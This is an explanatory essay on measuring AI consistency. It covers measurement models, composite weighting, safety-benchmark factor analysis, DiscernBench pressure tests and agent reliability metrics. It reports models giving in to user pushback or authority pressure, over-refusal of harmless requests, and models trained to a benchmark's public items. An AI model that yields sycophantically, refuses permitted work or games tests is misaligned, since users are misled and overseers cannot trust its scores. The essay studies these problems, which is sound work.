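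*Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) describes these as two measurement models. In a *reflective* model, an unobserved trait generates the scores, as in the equation $x_i = \lambda_i f + e_i$ given earlier. In a *formative* model, the construct is a weighted sum of the scores:

$$C = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_kx_k.$$

Three thermometers in one room illustrate the reflective model. They should agree, and if they don't, at least one is faulty. A cost-of-living index illustrates the formative model, in which the components don't have to move together. Rent can rise while bread gets cheaper, and the index is still useful if its weights match what households buy.

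According to *A formative measurement validation methodology for survey questionnaires* (2025), error in a reflective model is a particular test's failure to represent the construct, whereas error in a formative model is the part of the construct that the tests leave out. Dropping a test from a reflective score therefore makes the estimate less precise, while dropping one from a formative score changes what the score measures.

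Most confusion comes from creating a score to summarize test results and then treating it as an estimate of a trait. Suppose a company averages its model's scores on a paraphrase test and an option-order test and advertises the model as consistent. A customer who concludes that the model will also keep its answers when users push back is assuming that one trait underlies all three kinds of consistency, which the correlations across models have not established.

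### Two models with the same average

Suppose that each score below is the share of questions on which an imagined model keeps its answer when it should.

| Test | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Order | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Framing | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Pressure | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Average | 0.80 | 0.80 |

If the four tests measure one trait, Model A's score of 0.40 under pressure is probably mostly error. Averaging is then useful because it tends to cancel out errors like the two Kearns gives as examples, a confusingly phrased question and a tired participant. If the tests measure separate risks, the 0.40 is the most important number in the table. It means that Model A gives up six in ten of the answers it should keep under pressure, and its consistency under paraphrase doesn't help a user who has just talked it out of one of those answers.

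The ranking depends entirely on the weights. If pressure has weight $w$ and the other three tests share the rest equally, A scores

$$0.933(1-w) + 0.40w = 0.933 - 0.533w,$$

while B scores 0.80 whatever the weights are. The two are equal at $w = 0.25$. Any extra weight on pressure puts B ahead, and any less puts A ahead.

Adding tests can also change the weights by accident. A second paraphrase test with the same results as the first would raise A's plain average to 0.83, while a second pressure test with the same results as the first would lower it to 0.72. Tests with equal weights can still affect the ranking unequally. If every model scores between 0.90 and 0.95 on paraphrase and between 0.20 and 0.90 on pressure, the ranking will depend mostly on the pressure scores.

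Defensible weights have to come from how people will use the model. If $q_i$ is how often users make each kind of change and $c_i$ is the cost of a failure, then

$$\text{expected cost} = \sum_i q_i\,c_i\,(1-x_i).$$

At a help desk where 90% of the changes are rewordings and 10% are mistaken objections, A's expected loss is 0.105 and B's is 0.20 if all failures count equally, so A is the better choice. If giving in to a mistaken objection counts five times as much as failing on a rewording, the expected loss is 0.345 for A and 0.28 for B, so B is better.

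### A single score for safety

Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, checked whether one score could represent eight safety benchmarks. None of the eight is a consistency test, but the problem is the same. For each benchmark they estimated every model's ability $\theta$ from

$$P(\text{safe answer}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - b)}},$$

where $b$ is the difficulty of a question and $a$ is how sharply it separates models of higher and lower ability. They then ran a factor analysis on the abilities of 134 models. One factor explained 47% of the variance and fitted poorly. Three factors explained 77%, and the researchers named them refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm.

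A plain average would hide a trade-off between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. Models that did well at refusing harmful requests on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench tended to do badly on OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless requests that look harmful (correlations between −0.67 and −0.77). Five of the eight benchmarks reward refusal and only OR-Bench-Hard penalises it directly. A model that refused everything would be useless, but it could still average about 0.83 across those six.

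Fonseca Rivera and colleagues recommend reporting abilities separately where the benchmarks fall into separate groups, and justifying the weights in any combined score. The case against a single factor is stronger than the case for exactly three, since they acknowledge that the data don't clearly distinguish two factors from three. The two benchmarks that define the contextual harm factor are also the only two scored by string matching, so that factor may partly reflect the scoring method, which is the problem Campbell and Fiske warned about.

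### The model that always gives the same answer

A model that always answers "X" when asked about operations X and Y would score 1.00 on all four tests, higher than both A and B, because its answer never changes. In *From Prompts to Constructs*, Lin (2027) gives the example of a clinical thermometer in boiling water, which shows the same reading every time because it has reached the top of its scale.

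One remedy is to normalise, as Oesterheld did, by dividing the variation that rewording causes by the overall variation in a model's answers. Another is to report accuracy next to consistency. A third is to include changes that should alter the answer, such as swapping the survival figures so that Y becomes the better operation. A tester can then calculate

$$D = P(\text{same answer} \mid \text{irrelevant change}) - P(\text{same answer} \mid \text{relevant change}).$$

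The table applies all three to imagined models, on a test where X is right half the time.

| Imagined model | Same answer after rewording | Variation due to rewording | Accuracy | $D$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always says X | 100% | Undefined (0 ÷ 0) | 50% | 0 |
| Picks at random | 50% | 100% | 50% | 0 |
| Always picks the worse operation | 100% | 0% | 0% | 1 |
| Always picks the better operation | 100% | 0% | 100% | 1 |

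Normalising detects the first two models, but the normalised score of a model that almost always says X would depend on a handful of answers. $D$ is more stable for such a model. Any model that ignores the question scores 0 on $D$, even one that says X at random 90% of the time, because its answers match equally often whether or not the change matters. Correction selectivity uses a similar subtraction for users' corrections.

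Neither measure separates the last two models, which both follow a rule perfectly. Accuracy does separate them, but many questions about values have no right answer. Using accuracy also brings capability back into the score. If a benchmark counts only the questions that a model gets right in every version, a knowledgeable model can beat a more consistent one that knows less. Scoring each model only on the questions it first got right removes that advantage, but the model that always says X then scores 100% again.

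### Consistent decisions under pressure

*DiscernBench* (Sheshanarayana and Magar, 2026) tested eight models on 600 workplace situations drawn from real incident reports and similar records. In one, a chief pilot tells a pilot to fly passengers at night, although the pilot hasn't completed the required night training on that type of aircraft. The model has to cooperate, refuse or escalate to someone with more authority. Each request has a neutral version, an urgent one, one that invokes authority and one that appeals to the team. The *Pressure Consistency Score* is the share of situations in which the model makes the same decision for all four versions.

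| Model | Same decision in all four versions | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 88.3% | 44.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 87.0% | 40.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.3% | 50.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.8% | 72.3% |
| Phi-4 14B | 83.8% | 68.9% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 83.5% | 63.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 79.8% | 59.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 77.8% | 73.2% |

The three most consistent of the eight models were also the three least accurate, and the most accurate model had the lowest consistency score. Consistency and accuracy correlate at −0.70 across the eight models, though with so few models the 95% interval just reaches zero. Sheshanarayana and Magar warn that the score measures consistency, not correctness, so readers should interpret it together with accuracy.

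The other figures suggest that some of the consistency came from a tendency to comply with most requests, which would usually produce the same answer four times in a row. Qwen 2.5 7B never escalated a request that it should have handled itself, and it correctly refused only 21% of the requests that called for refusal, so it must have complied with the other 79%.

The score also combines several kinds of instability. Each model answered each version once, and the benchmark has no neutral paraphrases for comparison, so a changed decision could come from pressure, wording or chance.

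### A reliability profile for agents

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, by Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, separates more of these properties. It groups its twelve metrics under four headings adapted from fields such as aviation and nuclear power.

| Dimension | What its metrics cover |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs of one task have the same outcome, use the same kinds of action in the same order, and cost about the same |
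| Robustness | How much accuracy survives when tools fail, data formats change or someone rewords the instructions |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success rate and separates its successes from its failures |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks rules, and how much harm results when it does |

The framework defines "consistency" as stability when nothing changes, and it treats stability across paraphrases as robustness. It does not test the effects of framing or of a user who pushes back.

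Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on 165 general-assistant tasks and 26 customer-service tasks, running each task five times. Accuracy rose steadily over that period, but overall reliability improved only slightly, and its components improved by different amounts. Newer models were much better at matching their confidence to their success rate, but hardly better at getting the same outcome on every run. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

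The overall score, an equal average of consistency, robustness and predictability, is a summary rather than an estimate of a trait. Rabanser and colleagues leave out safety because an average would hide an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1%. They also tell users to change the weights to suit the task, since a brainstorming tool, for example, ought to vary its ideas.

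As a summary, it can still mislead anyone who reads it alone. If $\hat p_t$ is an agent's success rate on task $t$ over its five runs, then

$$\text{outcome consistency} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(2\hat p_t - 1)^2.$$

An agent that fails every time scores 1. Reliable failure may therefore explain some of the small models' good results, although the researchers suggest that larger models vary more because they know more ways to solve a task. Sampling noise also inflates the score. An agent that succeeds at random half the time should score 0, but with five runs its score will average 0.2.

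An agent could get perfect scores for consistency, robustness and predictability, and so an overall score of 1.00, with an accuracy under 4%. Such an agent would always solve the same one of the 26 customer-service tasks, even when tools fail or someone rewords the instructions. It would give up on the other 25 in the same way every time and report no confidence in the result. Rabanser and colleagues designed the metrics to be independent of accuracy, which they report separately, so this is a reason to read the two together rather than a flaw in the metrics.

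The overall score is also a poor guide to sensitivity to paraphrase. The paraphrase metric is a third of the robustness score, which is a third of the overall score, so a 30-point fall in the metric lowers the overall score by only 3.3 points. The metric also compares only total accuracy, so gains on some items can cancel out losses on others.

### Checks for a consistency score

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks with a team of 29 experts. About 61% of the benchmarks treated their subject as a composite of several abilities, and only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. The paper recommends measuring each part separately, which would have exposed Model A's weakness. Its other recommendations suggest further checks to make before relying on a consistency score.

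A valid score must first be repeatable, so a second run with new samples and new wordings should give nearly the same scores and ranking. If each of the four tests had 200 independent questions, two models scoring around 0.80 would need to differ by about 0.04 for chance to be an unlikely explanation. Comparing the models question by question could reduce that margin. A repeatable score still goes out of date. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) argue in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that a claim of reliability needs a definition of failure, stated operating conditions and evidence, and that the evidence expires when the model, its data or its tools change.

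A consistency score also needs controls for capability. Bean and colleagues advise testing any extra skill that a benchmark requires, such as following a strict answer format, and adjusting for it. Someone proposing a consistency score should show that it still distinguishes between models of similar accuracy, because otherwise an ordinary benchmark would work as well.

The hardest test of a consistency score is whether it predicts behaviour under changes it doesn't include. A researcher could build the score from three kinds of perturbation and check whether it predicts consistency under the fourth better than capability alone does. Without the pressure test, Model A averages 0.93 and Model B 0.80, so the score would predict that A is firmer under pressure, when it is half as firm as B. If such failures were common across real models, the score could still summarise the risks it covers,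 but it shouldn't be used to predict the others.

Finally, the score should stay informative after developers start training for it. Bean and colleagues recommend keeping some test questions secret. A consistency benchmark should also keep whole kinds of prompt change secret, because a model can learn to ignore one sort of cue without becoming more consistent in general. Lin notes that models can answer familiar questionnaires coherently but lose that coherence when the phrasing is less familiar. The secret set should include wrong claims from users and changes that ought to alter the answer, since some consistency training has amplified sycophancy. If a model's public score rises from 0.80 to 0.95 while its score on the secret changes stays at 0.80, its developer has trained it for the test.
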